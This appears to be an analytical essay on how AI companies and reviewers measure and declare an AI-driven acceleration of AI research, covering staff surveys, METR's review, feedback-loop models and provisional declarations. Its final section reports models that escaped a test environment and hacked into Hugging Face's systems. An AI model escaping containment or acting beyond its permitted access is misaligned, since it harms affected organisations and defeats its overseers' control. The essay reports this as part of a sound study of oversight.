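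In the interviews, the people behind the gains that Anthropic could identify confirmed that they had made them without significant help from the models available at the time. This is useful evidence, because researchers usually know where an idea came from. They are less able to judge how much longer the idea would have taken without AI. If models wrote the code for a researcher's experiments, and this led the researcher to an idea in three months instead of five, the idea came from the researcher, but AI still sped up progress.

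Anthropic's staff survey from February also makes it harder to accept that AI gave no significant help. The median respondent thought Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity, and nobody rated it a bigger improvement on Opus 4.5 than Opus 4.5 had been on the model before it. The models that staff used while building Mythos Preview were therefore probably quite helpful too. Both findings can be true if AI sped up routine work while people supplied the decisive ideas. Alternatively, respondents may have overestimated their productivity gains.

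Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic keeps the details of the advances secret. It gave external reviewers more information, but published only their test results, not whether they agreed about the cause.

Anthropic summarised its argument about earlier models as "The measurement looks backward; the threshold looks forward." The trend up to Mythos Preview reflects only its predecessors' help, which anyone can check without private data. But this argument is not evidence that AI did not cause the speedup. If weaker models had already doubled the pace, a stronger one would presumably help at least as much. The argument shows only that nobody yet knew in April how much Mythos Preview itself would contribute.

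Staff had used Mythos Preview since February, so its contribution could first show up in the models of the following months. In July, the newest models were still above the old trend, but Anthropic saw no further bend. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a single human breakthrough should lift only a model or two before its effect fades. If the trend stays steep, something must keep driving it, and by July AI help was one candidate.

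The claims of AI discoveries became weaker when Anthropic followed up on them. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, the full timeline made it less clear who deserved the credit. Anthropic acknowledges some selection bias, because it followed up only on claims that favoured the model and did not look for model contributions that staff had overlooked or credited to themselves.

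Independent discovery may also be the wrong standard, because a model that reliably carries out other people's plans could greatly speed up research without discovering anything. Anthropic also didn't publish the claims or say how many there were, so outsiders can't judge how much they shrank.

A test by an external partner gives outsiders a little more evidence. The partner gave an early version of Mythos Preview a machine-learning problem with an unpublished solution. The model found four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find and implement what Mythos Preview did. It missed the fifth insight because it judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little, and ran out of time. The testers warned that the problem gave much quicker and clearer feedback than most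 AI research does. The result fits Anthropic's view that the model is better at carrying out research than at directing it, but it shows that the model can supply some of the insights when they are easy to check.

Three of the four reasons that Anthropic called independent rely on employees judging how much AI had helped. If employees tend to misjudge AI's contribution, then the interviews, the uplift estimate and the follow-up on discoveries could all be wrong in the same direction. The fourth reason, about earlier models, would not by itself establish what caused the speedup.

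### From a fourfold uplift to the pace of progress

Anthropic did not publish the formula behind its estimate that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the reported uplift of 4 (a geometric mean), or about 40. But if the progress multiplier equals the uplift raised to a fixed power e, then

40^e = 2, so e = ln 2 / ln 40 ≈ 0.19

and the multiplier at the reported uplift is

4^0.19 ≈ 1.3

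The figure of 1.3 is an inference. Anthropic itself stated only that the multiplier was below 2.

Redwood Research's formula gives nearly the same answer if an uplift of 40 has to produce a doubling. Algorithms would then have to improve 2.5 times as fast, which implies an exponent on labour of about 0.25. With that exponent, an uplift of 4 would give a multiplier of 1.27. But the exponent is below the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that Redwood Research finds plausible, which is why it finds Anthropic's estimate so hard to believe.

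A fixed power is also only one possible relationship. Suppose instead that AI speeds up some steps of research and leaves others alone, such as waiting for experiments to finish. If the steps that AI speeds up originally took a share f of the time, and AI makes them u times as fast, the multiplier is

1 / (1 − f + f/u)

If an uplift of 40 doubles progress, f must be about 0.51, and an uplift of 4 then gives a multiplier of 1.6. In this model, most of the benefit comes from the early gains in uplift, and even an unlimited uplift would give a multiplier of only about 2.05. The next table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

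| Assumption | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|
| Power law, doubling at an uplift of 40 | 1.3 |
| Power law, doubling at an uplift of 20 | 1.4 |
| Power law, doubling at an uplift of 80 | 1.2 |
| AI speeds up only some steps, doubling at 40 | 1.6 |
| Redwood Research's formula with its own exponent | 1.8 |
| Power law, doubling at 40, but a true uplift of only 1.55 | 1.1 |

The last row uses Redwood Research's guess at the uplift in the strict sense. Every result is below 2, so Anthropic's conclusion about April holds even if its assumptions are off by a fair amount.

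This argument would fail if AI also let researchers do more with the same compute, because all these calculations treat AI as extra labour and the amount of compute as fixed. A model could do this by choosing better experiments or making code run faster, and a survey about saved working time could miss the effect. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview made code for training a language model run 52 times as fast on average. Anthropic later added a version that starts from optimised code, and Opus 5 still made it run 14 times as fast. The code for a company's largest training runs has probably had far more attention than a test problem, so the gains there should be much smaller. But even a 50% gain in experimental efficiency would matter when compute is the bottleneck.

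The exponent matters even more for predicting when a doubling will come. If the uplift kept doubling every year from 4 in April 2026, it would reach Redwood Research's figure of 5.3 in about five months, but would take more than three years to reach 40. Outsiders can repeat this arithmetic with any exponent, but they can't check Anthropic's because Anthropic has published neither the exponent nor the individual survey answers.

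### The staff surveys

In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Opus 4.6 had done so well on the automated tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to show it fell short, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether three months of better tools and prompting could make the model a drop-in replacement for such a researcher.

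Eleven respondents thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five more optimistic respondents to clarify their answers. It reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and it gave the final result as none out of 16.

The same survey produced the median uplift of 2, with estimates ranging from 1.3 to 8 and a mean of about 2.5. These estimates were lower than those in earlier surveys, which had concentrated on heavy users of AI. This survey deliberately included people in infrastructure and maintenance. The choice of respondents can therefore change the measured uplift even when the model stays the same, so it is risky to read the rise from about 2 in February to about 4 in April as a doubling in two months.

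Anthropic asked 18 people whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher. (The uplift of 4 came from a separate survey, whose size Anthropic did not publish.) One respondent thought the model was already a drop-in replacement, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work. Anthropic suspected that talking with the respondents would lower these numbers, as it had for Opus 4.6, but did not do so this time.

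Before any follow-up, five of 16 respondents gave a worrying answer about Opus 4.6, and five of 18 did so about Mythos Preview. Yet Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a striking leap over Opus 4.6. The samples are tiny, and respondents may have come to expect more of an entry-level researcher. Even so, a survey that gives about the same result for two such different models is a poor way to detect when a model crosses a threshold.

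### METR's review of the February risk report

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 used the Opus 4.6 survey to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Based on the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed.

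METR mainly objected that the survey's lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 45% and someone who thought it was zero had to tick the same box, so the answers could not show that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people write any percentage.

The survey may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Its title referred to ASL-4, Anthropic's name for a stricter level of safeguards, and staff were told at the start that the survey would help decide whether those safeguards applied. The table with the key question was labelled as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic also followed up only with respondents whose answers implied a high risk, which could lower the number of such answers but not raise it. METR saw summaries of these conversations and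 found no sign of strong pressure.

METR also found that the published count was wrong. One of the five respondents Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted this as a no. The correct count was fifteen people who put the chance below 50% and one who did not answer. METR (2026) treated the miscount as a significant issue in its original review, but removed the issue from an updated version because METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

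Even a result of none out of 16 would prove little, because up to about 17% of all technical staff could still hold the opposite view (at 95% confidence, if the 16 were a random sample).

Anthropic argued in its report that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR raised a more basic objection, that AI could greatly accelerate progress well before that point, for example if it did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. A survey about replacing researchers would not detect this acceleration, and neither would checking whether a model's discoveries were really its own.

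METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without anyone credibly reporting that it had automated a risky field of research. This kind of evidence takes time to accumulate and does not exist for a model that a company uses only internally. Mythos Preview went only to selected partners, so outsiders had far less of this evidence.

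The review also shows how far outside checks can fall behind. METR began on March 6, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14, and delivered both versions on April 27, after 52 days. It published them on May 8. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since February 24, and the company announced the model on April 7. The review covers only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so when it was finished, it did not cover Anthropic's best model.

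Anthropic also had the right to veto publication. It did not use the veto or ask for any redactions, and METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes. But when a company has a veto, readers can't know whether it would have allowed a harsher review to be published.

### How well people judge their own speedup

METR doubted the survey partly because of its own experiments. In a randomised trial published in July 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

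The developers thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast with AI when they had worked 0.84 times as fast, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their actual uplift would be about 2.7 instead of 4, and the progress multiplier under the power law would be 1.2 instead of 1.3. The trial shows that experienced people can get even the direction of the effect wrong, but it can't be used to reliably correct a survey taken in 2026, because the tools have improved enormously and Anthropic's staff have much more practice with them.

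METR repeated the experiment with newer tools from late 2025 and reported in February 2026 that AI now seemed to save time. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

METR thought these estimates were probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because METR might require them to do those tasks without it. The trial therefore tended to miss the tasks on which AI helped most. METR decided to change the design. As AI becomes more useful, it is harder to find people willing to work without it, so the most direct way of measuring its effect becomes less reliable as the effect grows.

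A company could avoid part of this problem by comparing a new model with its predecessor instead of with no AI. It could give the new model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the other teams and compare how much the two groups get done. Few researchers would refuse to take part, since everyone would still have AI help. The comparison would measure uplift better than a survey, but it would not measure overall progress, because teams share results and compete for the same compute.

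Records of finished work don't depend on anyone's memory, but they can also be misleading. Anthropic reported that its engineers were each contributing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but said this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. AI makes code easier to write, so people write more of it, including less valuable code.

METR also recommended that Anthropic track how efficient its algorithms are and how much it spends on different inputs to research. If algorithms improved faster while staff and research compute grew at their usual rate, AI would become a much more likely explanation for the speedup. These records would also show whether added staff and chips had doubled the pace on their own.

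### Anthropic's findings since February

Anthropic has kept concluding that it has not crossed its threshold, usually with a warning that the conclusion is getting weaker.

| Date in 2026 | Subject | Finding on automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not crossed, but the case is weaker than for any earlier model |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Not crossed, with less confidence than for any earlier model |
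| June | Claude Sonnet 5 | Not crossed, as it is weaker than Mythos 5 on every automated test |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Not crossed, and no sustained doubling caused by AI |
| August | Second Risk Report | AI makes research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast |

The finding for Sonnet 5 is the easiest to defend, because Anthropic only had to compare it with a stronger model that it had already assessed. For Opus 5, Anthropic used its capability index and internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research, which combine direct estimates of productivity with records of how staff use AI and what they produce. Anthropic concluded that AI was speeding up its work meaningfully, mostly in engineering and less in research judgement, but had not produced a sustained doubling. It would also have expected internal use to jump if Opus 5 were much better at research than Mythos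 5, but it saw no jump when Opus 5 arrived.

Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic, for competitive reasons, publishes only some of its internal measures. The word "sustained" also matters, because a doubling that began in June would not have been sustained by July 24, when Anthropic published the finding. And the current threshold covers a doubling that Anthropic expects, which measurements of past progress cannot rule out.

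The Risk Report of August 14 moved closer to a declaration. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, though it did not yet believe the work was twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found the company noticeably less confident in that rating because models had outgrown the best tests.

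Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic also had a stronger model it did not plan to release, so outsiders could learn nothing about that model from public use. An external review would have helped. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi pointed out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in Anthropic's governance, could have requested one but had not.

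METR found in November that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, so the company can no longer easily rule out an AI speedup by arguing that its pace hasn't increased. The main question now is how much of the doubling AI caused.

A rough calculation shows why people could disagree about that. Anthropic's uplift of 4 compares its staff with people who have no AI, but its staff already had some AI help before October 2025. If their uplift was 2 before then and 4 afterwards, the progress multiplier rose from 1.31 to 1.76 under Redwood Research's formula, so AI made progress about 1.35 times as fast as before. Under the power law inferred from Anthropic's estimate, AI made it only 1.14 times as fast. METR's main measurement was a ratio of 1.9, so other causes would have to account for a further factor of 1.4 under the formula or 1.7 under the power law. On a logarithmic scale, where the factors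 add up, AI would account for nearly half of the speedup or only about a fifth.

AI would surely count as a substantial cause if it explained nearly half of the speedup, but a fifth is debatable. The starting uplift of 2 is a guess, and the uplift may well have risen since April. If it had reached 8 by the autumn, Redwood Research's formula would give a factor of 1.85, enough for AI to explain almost the whole speedup without any extra staff or chips.

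## How much progress passes during the delay

AI keeps improving while people wait for a declaration, so the cost of a lag depends on how fast AI advances in the meantime. A convenient unit is a month of progress at the old speed, meaning the speed before AI crossed the milestone. If progress runs at m times the old speed for a lag of L months, the amount that passes before the declaration is

progress = m × L

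The NBER takes 7.3 months on average to announce a peak. If an AI milestone took as long, about 15 months' worth of progress would pass at double speed, and about 37 months' worth at five times the old speed. (Without the speedup, 7.3 months' worth would have passed.)

The pace may also keep rising during the lag. If it starts at twice the old speed and doubles every d months, the amount is

progress = (2d / ln 2) × (2^(L/d) − 1)

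If the pace doubles every six months, about 23 months of progress at the old speed passes during a lag of 7.3 months. By then the pace is 4.6 times the old speed, so a declaration that progress has doubled is already badly out of date. The table also includes lags of three months and 13 months. METR's report came 13 months after the likely start of Anthropic's speedup. All amounts are in months of progress at the old speed.

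| Lag | Steady 2× | Steady 5× | 2×, doubling every 12 months | 2×, doubling every 6 months | 2×, doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 | 15 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| 7.3 months | 15 | 37 | 18 | 23 | 38 |
| 13 months | 26 | 65 | 39 | 60 | 166 |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody knows how quickly the pace of progress would rise. This uncertainty hardly matters for a three-month lag. If the pace starts at double speed, six to nine months' worth of progress passes during the lag in every case. During a 13-month lag, anywhere from about two years' worth to almost 14 years' worth could pass.

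### Larger speedups are easier to detect

Large speedups show up in the data sooner than small ones, so applying the same lag to every speedup overstates how much progress passes before the large ones are detected. Multiplying the detection times from the earlier formula by the speed gives similar amounts for all three speedups: 7.9 months' worth of progress for a doubling, 7.5 for a tripling and 7.9 for a fivefold speedup.

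Detection time is proportional to 1/(m − 1)^(2/3), so the progress that passes before detection is proportional to m/(m − 1)^(2/3). This is lowest at three times the old speed and changes little between two and five times. Noisier data increase the amount at every speed. With twice the measurement error, 12 to 13 months' worth of progress passes. More realistic assumptions about what the analyst knows increase it further, but it still hardly depends on the size of the speedup.

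When progress is more than five times as fast as before, the analyst's delay is mostly spent waiting for the next model. In the illustration, a new record arrives every 1.6 months. At ten times the old speed, progress that used to take 16 months would happen before the first new record, and 32 months' worth would happen before a second record showed that the first was not a fluke. Companies might release models more often if progress were faster, but probably not ten times as often, since training a new generation can take months.

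A large speedup does not by itself make it faster to find the cause, get an outside review or deliberate. Suppose these steps take three months after detection, which is not pessimistic given that METR's review of a single risk report took 52 days.

| Speed | Detection time | Progress during detection | Progress during three months of checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4.0 months | 8 | 6 | 14 |
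| 3× | 2.5 months | 7.5 | 9 | 16.5 |
| 5× | 1.6 months | 8 | 15 | 23 |
| 10× | 1.6 months | 16 | 30 | 46 |

At twice the old speed, most of the progress made during the delay happens during detection. At five or ten times the old speed, about two-thirds of it happens while people check the finding and decide what to call it. A company that expects a large speedup would therefore gain more from a quicker review than from better benchmarks. AI might help analyse the evidence, but people would still have to read the analysis, question it and agree on a decision.

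### The feedback loop in AI software

Whether the pace levels off or keeps rising depends largely on software-driven acceleration. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the feedback loop behind it with a toy model, in which AI systems do all AI research on a fixed number of chips. The model starts with one AI researcher writing one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough to run two AI researchers. Each further doubling of efficiency takes more papers than the last, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first.

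If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many papers, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Each doubling is then three-quarters as long as the one before, so even infinitely many would take only 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months in total. Infinite progress is impossible, and Forethought expects physical limits to slow the process at some point. But in this model, a loop can speed up even though discoveries keep getting harder.

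The returns parameter, r, describes the balance between these two forces. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each software doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, but there are twice as many AI researchers to do it. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

q = 2^(1/r) / 2

If r is above 1, q is below 1 and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if r is below 1, each takes longer than the last. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 when progress fizzles and 1.7 when it explodes.

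Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Forethought relies mainly on an Epoch AI analysis of computer vision, which gave a median of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical formulas.

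The amount of progress also depends on the starting speed. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI software has been doubling about every six months. It suggests that full automation might cut this to roughly a month or two, because a company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. The next table assumes that the first doubling takes one month and hardware stays fixed. The last column converts the result into months of software progress at the old six-month doubling pace.

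| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Progress during a 7.3-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 2.2 times | 190 years | 17 months |
| 0.8 | 1.2 times | 2 years | 30 months |
| 1 | Same | 10 months | 44 months |
| 1.4 | 0.82 times | 4.8 months | Unlimited in the model |
| 2.4 | 0.67 times | 3.0 months | Unlimited in the model |

(The value 0.47 is the estimate of 1.4 after a correction for scarce computing power, explained below.)

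Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient and would take five years at the old pace. At an r of 1.4, the whole steep phase lasts less than six months, or about 11 months if the first doubling takes two months instead of one. A committee as slow as the NBER could easily announce the start of such a phase after the phase had ended.

Even when r is well below 1, a good deal of progress happens in the first 7.3 months, because automation starts with a large jump in speed. Over a lag of this length, that jump can matter as much as whether the feedback loop eventually dies out.

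How far the process could go is even less certain than how fast. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, estimated the limits of software improvement partly from interviews in which people guessed the size of the remaining gains. In a comment on the paper, one of the authors agreed that the range for those limits should be much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely than the paper suggests.

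### Scarce compute and slow training runs

Epoch AI researchers Ho and Whitfill think the data behind these estimates are weaker than most people realise. Counting papers on language processing is one way to measure research effort on language models, but it misses ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses a technique inspired by work in computer vision. Analysts also have only an average growth rate for software efficiency, so they have to assume efficiency improved steadily.

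As an alternative, Ho and Whitfill used the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute since late 2022. On a logarithmic scale, compute grew by 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1. If compute counts for two-thirds of research input, then

r ≈ 1.1 / (2/3 × 1.3 + 1/3 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is just below the threshold, but the method leaves out academic research, which also helped improve the software. Academic inputs have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r.

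A bigger problem is that staff and compute both grew during the period these estimates are based on, while compute stays fixed in a software-only loop. If AI researchers supply only a third of the research input, r falls to a third of its value, which lowers 1.4 to 0.47 and puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1. If researchers can't make any progress without more compute for experiments, no value of r would produce an explosion.

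Forethought responds that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. This works if they can learn what they need from small experiments. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the final training run, the number they can run stays about the same however efficient the software gets. Ho and Whitfill cite earlier work in which labour could replace compute if experiments could be small, but the two were strong complements if experiments had to be near the largest scale. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much this affects their discoveries. But testing whether ideas work at the largest scale takes as much compute as a leading training run, which few organisations have.

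Time also limits progress, because experiments take time to run and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill point out that the standard model would instead allow enough researchers to make unlimited progress in five minutes. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that progress can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time each loop takes rapidly approaches zero. In the toy model it does, because each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. If every new generation needs at least a month of training, growth can still be very fast, but the model's eight-month limit no longer applies.

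Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the loop with a reproduction number R, similar to the one epidemiologists use for diseases. It compares how much a gain in AI's research ability adds to later research with how much harder further progress becomes. When R is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. However many researchers and chips a company adds, the extra progress can't double faster than once every

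τ × ln 2 / ln R

months, where τ is the length of a development cycle. With a three-month cycle, the shortest doubling time is 5.1 months if R is 1.5, and three months if R is 2. An acceleration that doubles every three to six months therefore seems possible, but a doubling every few weeks would require a much shorter cycle or a very strong loop.

Burtsev's paper presents a theoretical model and does not estimate R from data. The model suggests two reasons a milestone could be hard to declare. Just after R passes 1, gains grow so slowly that the change looks like ordinary progress. R can also be above 1 for the industry while it is below 1 in every company. Suppose each gain at one of two companies leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large at the same company and 0.4 times as large at the other. The total is 1.1, so gains grow across the pair, but neither company would find a self-amplifying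 loop by looking only at its own research.

### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate the strength of the loop today. They ask whether AI could keep accelerating with no growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs, and find that it could if

(return to research) × (research gain per ECI point) × (ECI gain from better software) > 1

The calculation assumes a return to research of 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. ECI rises 6.5 points each time software becomes about 2.7 times as efficient. The condition therefore holds if one extra ECI point makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

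Cunningham and colleagues compare this with experience by using the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave no uplift at the start and a fourfold uplift at the end, which is the figure from Anthropic's survey for Mythos Preview. That is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 ≈ 4, so the loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high. With Redwood Research's guess of 1.55, the gain would be less than 3% per point.

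This is consistent with METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. AI companies are still adding staff and chips, and a loop that could not sustain an acceleration on its own can amplify the effect of those additions.

But the conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that all software improvements raise efficiency tenfold a year. With that figure, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7% per point, so a 9% gain would exceed it. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, which the calculation leaves out.

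The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that each additional point now helps research more than earlier points did. In a July research note published by METR (2026), two of them conclude that an extended and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out, because the evidence for the various bottlenecks is not overwhelming.

An acceleration could also be real but temporary. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient. The total compute needed falls to 50.5% of what it was, so training becomes only 1.98 times as efficient, and further work on the improved process gains almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. It could end before anyone declared it, as a short recession can, but the more capable models would remain.

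The spurt might also be narrow. AI could get much better at improving algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and programming, without improving as fast at messier work. A capability index built mostly from programming and mathematics tests would then overstate how quickly the rest of the economy would change.

Economic growth could strengthen the loop, because more capable AI earns money that pays for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple simulation in which fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors led to unlimited growth within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this as long as automation advanced fast enough. But the loop also depends on permission to build data centres for the chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led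 to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### What forecasters expected

In the 2025 survey that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, the AI forecasting specialists and superforecasters thought a threefold acceleration before 2029 was possible but unlikely. Both groups also doubted that physical compute would start growing much faster, and considered post-training the most likely source of a sharp acceleration.

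The survey also asked which evidence would change people's minds. Neither group thought it would mean much if AI beat humans on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks that take people about a day, because many participants already expected that by 2027. The specialists would have thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The specialists would have learned most from the panel's agreement, but that may take months, while a benchmark result is available within days.

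The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a year in which world energy consumption doubled or halved. For every event, the specialists' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. A person can therefore expect a large acceleration and still think a delay of several months would do little harm.

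The superforecasters attributed their low estimates to technical barriers, physical barriers and human intervention. Physical barriers would slow the effects of AI whether or not anyone declared a milestone, but people can only intervene if they know in time that something is happening. The low estimates therefore depend partly on people getting some early warning, even if it is not an official declaration.

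The survey is weak evidence about the probabilities themselves because it had so few participants, and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. METR chose the specialists for their experience with AI research or AI forecasting, and they do not represent AI researchers in general. The survey also predates most of the speedup that METR later measured at Anthropic, so the same people might give higher numbers today.

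### When a delay of several months matters

A lag of several months does limited harm if AI raises the pace of progress once and then leaves it there. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts something similar, arguing that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential because adding compute and AI agents also adds loss and repetition. If the pace doubles and stays there, a 7.3-month lag lets through an extra 7.3 months' worth of progress, measured at the old pace. Precautions that a company designed for a doubling still suit the pace when the declaration comes.

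In a slower, economy-wide explosion, the effect of a lag depends on when it occurs. Seven months is only about a tenth of the six years in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues. A government could probably wait that long without serious harm early in the period, but not near the end, because most of the change in explosive growth happens then.

The declaration is useless as a trigger if full automation starts a loop with r well above 1 and compute does not hold it back. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) puts the chance that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is forecasting automation, not an explosion, so someone who doubts that r is that high could accept the forecast. If the first doubling after automation took a month and r were 1.4, a committee that took 7.3 months to decide would announce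 the start of the steep phase after software had reached its limits. An earlier milestone, such as a doubling of the pace of progress, would give useful warning only if it came well before full automation, and nobody knows how long that gap would be.

Between these extremes, the time needed to respond matters as much as the lag. Suppose AI progress starts at twice its old speed and its speed doubles every six months, and a company needs six months after the declaration to put stronger security in place. With a 7.3-month lag, the security is ready 13.3 months after the milestone. By then AI is advancing at about nine times the old speed and has made more than five years' worth of progress at that old speed.

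## Acting before the date is settled

An AI company can act on a milestone before anyone knows when its models crossed it. For example, it can issue a provisional declaration that a model may have crossed the milestone and that the company will treat it as crossed for now. The NBER's dating committee came close to this in December 1990, when it announced a likely range of months for the peak, four months before it settled on a single month.

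### Treating a threshold as crossed

OpenAI has made several provisional declarations under its Preparedness Framework. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High capability in biology. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the safeguards anyway. In February 2026 it took the same approach to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

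OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, describes test results for Astra from the previous few days. The company had concluded the night before publication that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities. It began moving work on Astra into isolated environments with restricted network access and paused any internal work that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. It also extended automated monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent.

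Confirming the finding took until September 1. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks, but its training data might have included some of the answers, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks.

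The provisional declaration therefore brought in stricter controls more than three weeks before OpenAI knew whether the model had crossed the threshold. That is encouraging, but it is only one case. The earlier designations are hard to assess because a provisional declaration does not claim that a model has crossed the threshold, so later evidence can't easily prove it wrong. OpenAI could treat every model as High for years without learning how often that was necessary.

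"Cannot rule out" could mean a 2% chance or a 40% chance, so a stated probability would help. If a company recorded the probability each time, outsiders could later check whether its 20% warnings came true about one time in five.

The cyber milestone is also a level of capability, so OpenAI could settle whether a model had reached it by running more tests. But a provisional declaration that AI had doubled the pace of progress would have to remain in effect for months while new models arrived, and the company would have to bear the burden of its precautions throughout.

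Anthropic acted without declaring that a model had crossed its threshold for automated research. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold already required more subjective judgements than Anthropic liked. It therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Such a report covers the risk that a model will undermine the work people give it, much like the document that crossing the threshold would have required. Anthropic published the report for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, even though it had determined that the model had not crossed the threshold.

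It is much easier to tell whether a model is clearly better than Opus 4.5 than whether it can replace a researcher. The easier test can trigger a report because a report takes little work and doesn't interrupt development. No company would agree to halt development every time a new model beat an old one.

### The disputed call of July 2026

Two weeks before OpenAI's announcement about Astra, some outside experts argued that the company had already reached the Critical level. Nolan (2026) interviewed several of them for *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models ...*. Their claim was about two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, which had escaped from a test environment and broken into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI says Astra was not involved, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased model. OpenAI's later finding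 about Astra therefore does not show that the experts were right in July.

They had a reasonable case. A model can reach the Critical level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, pointed out that the models had worked on their own for a weekend and chained several unknown flaws together. He thought that, on a plain reading of the framework, they had reached the Critical level.

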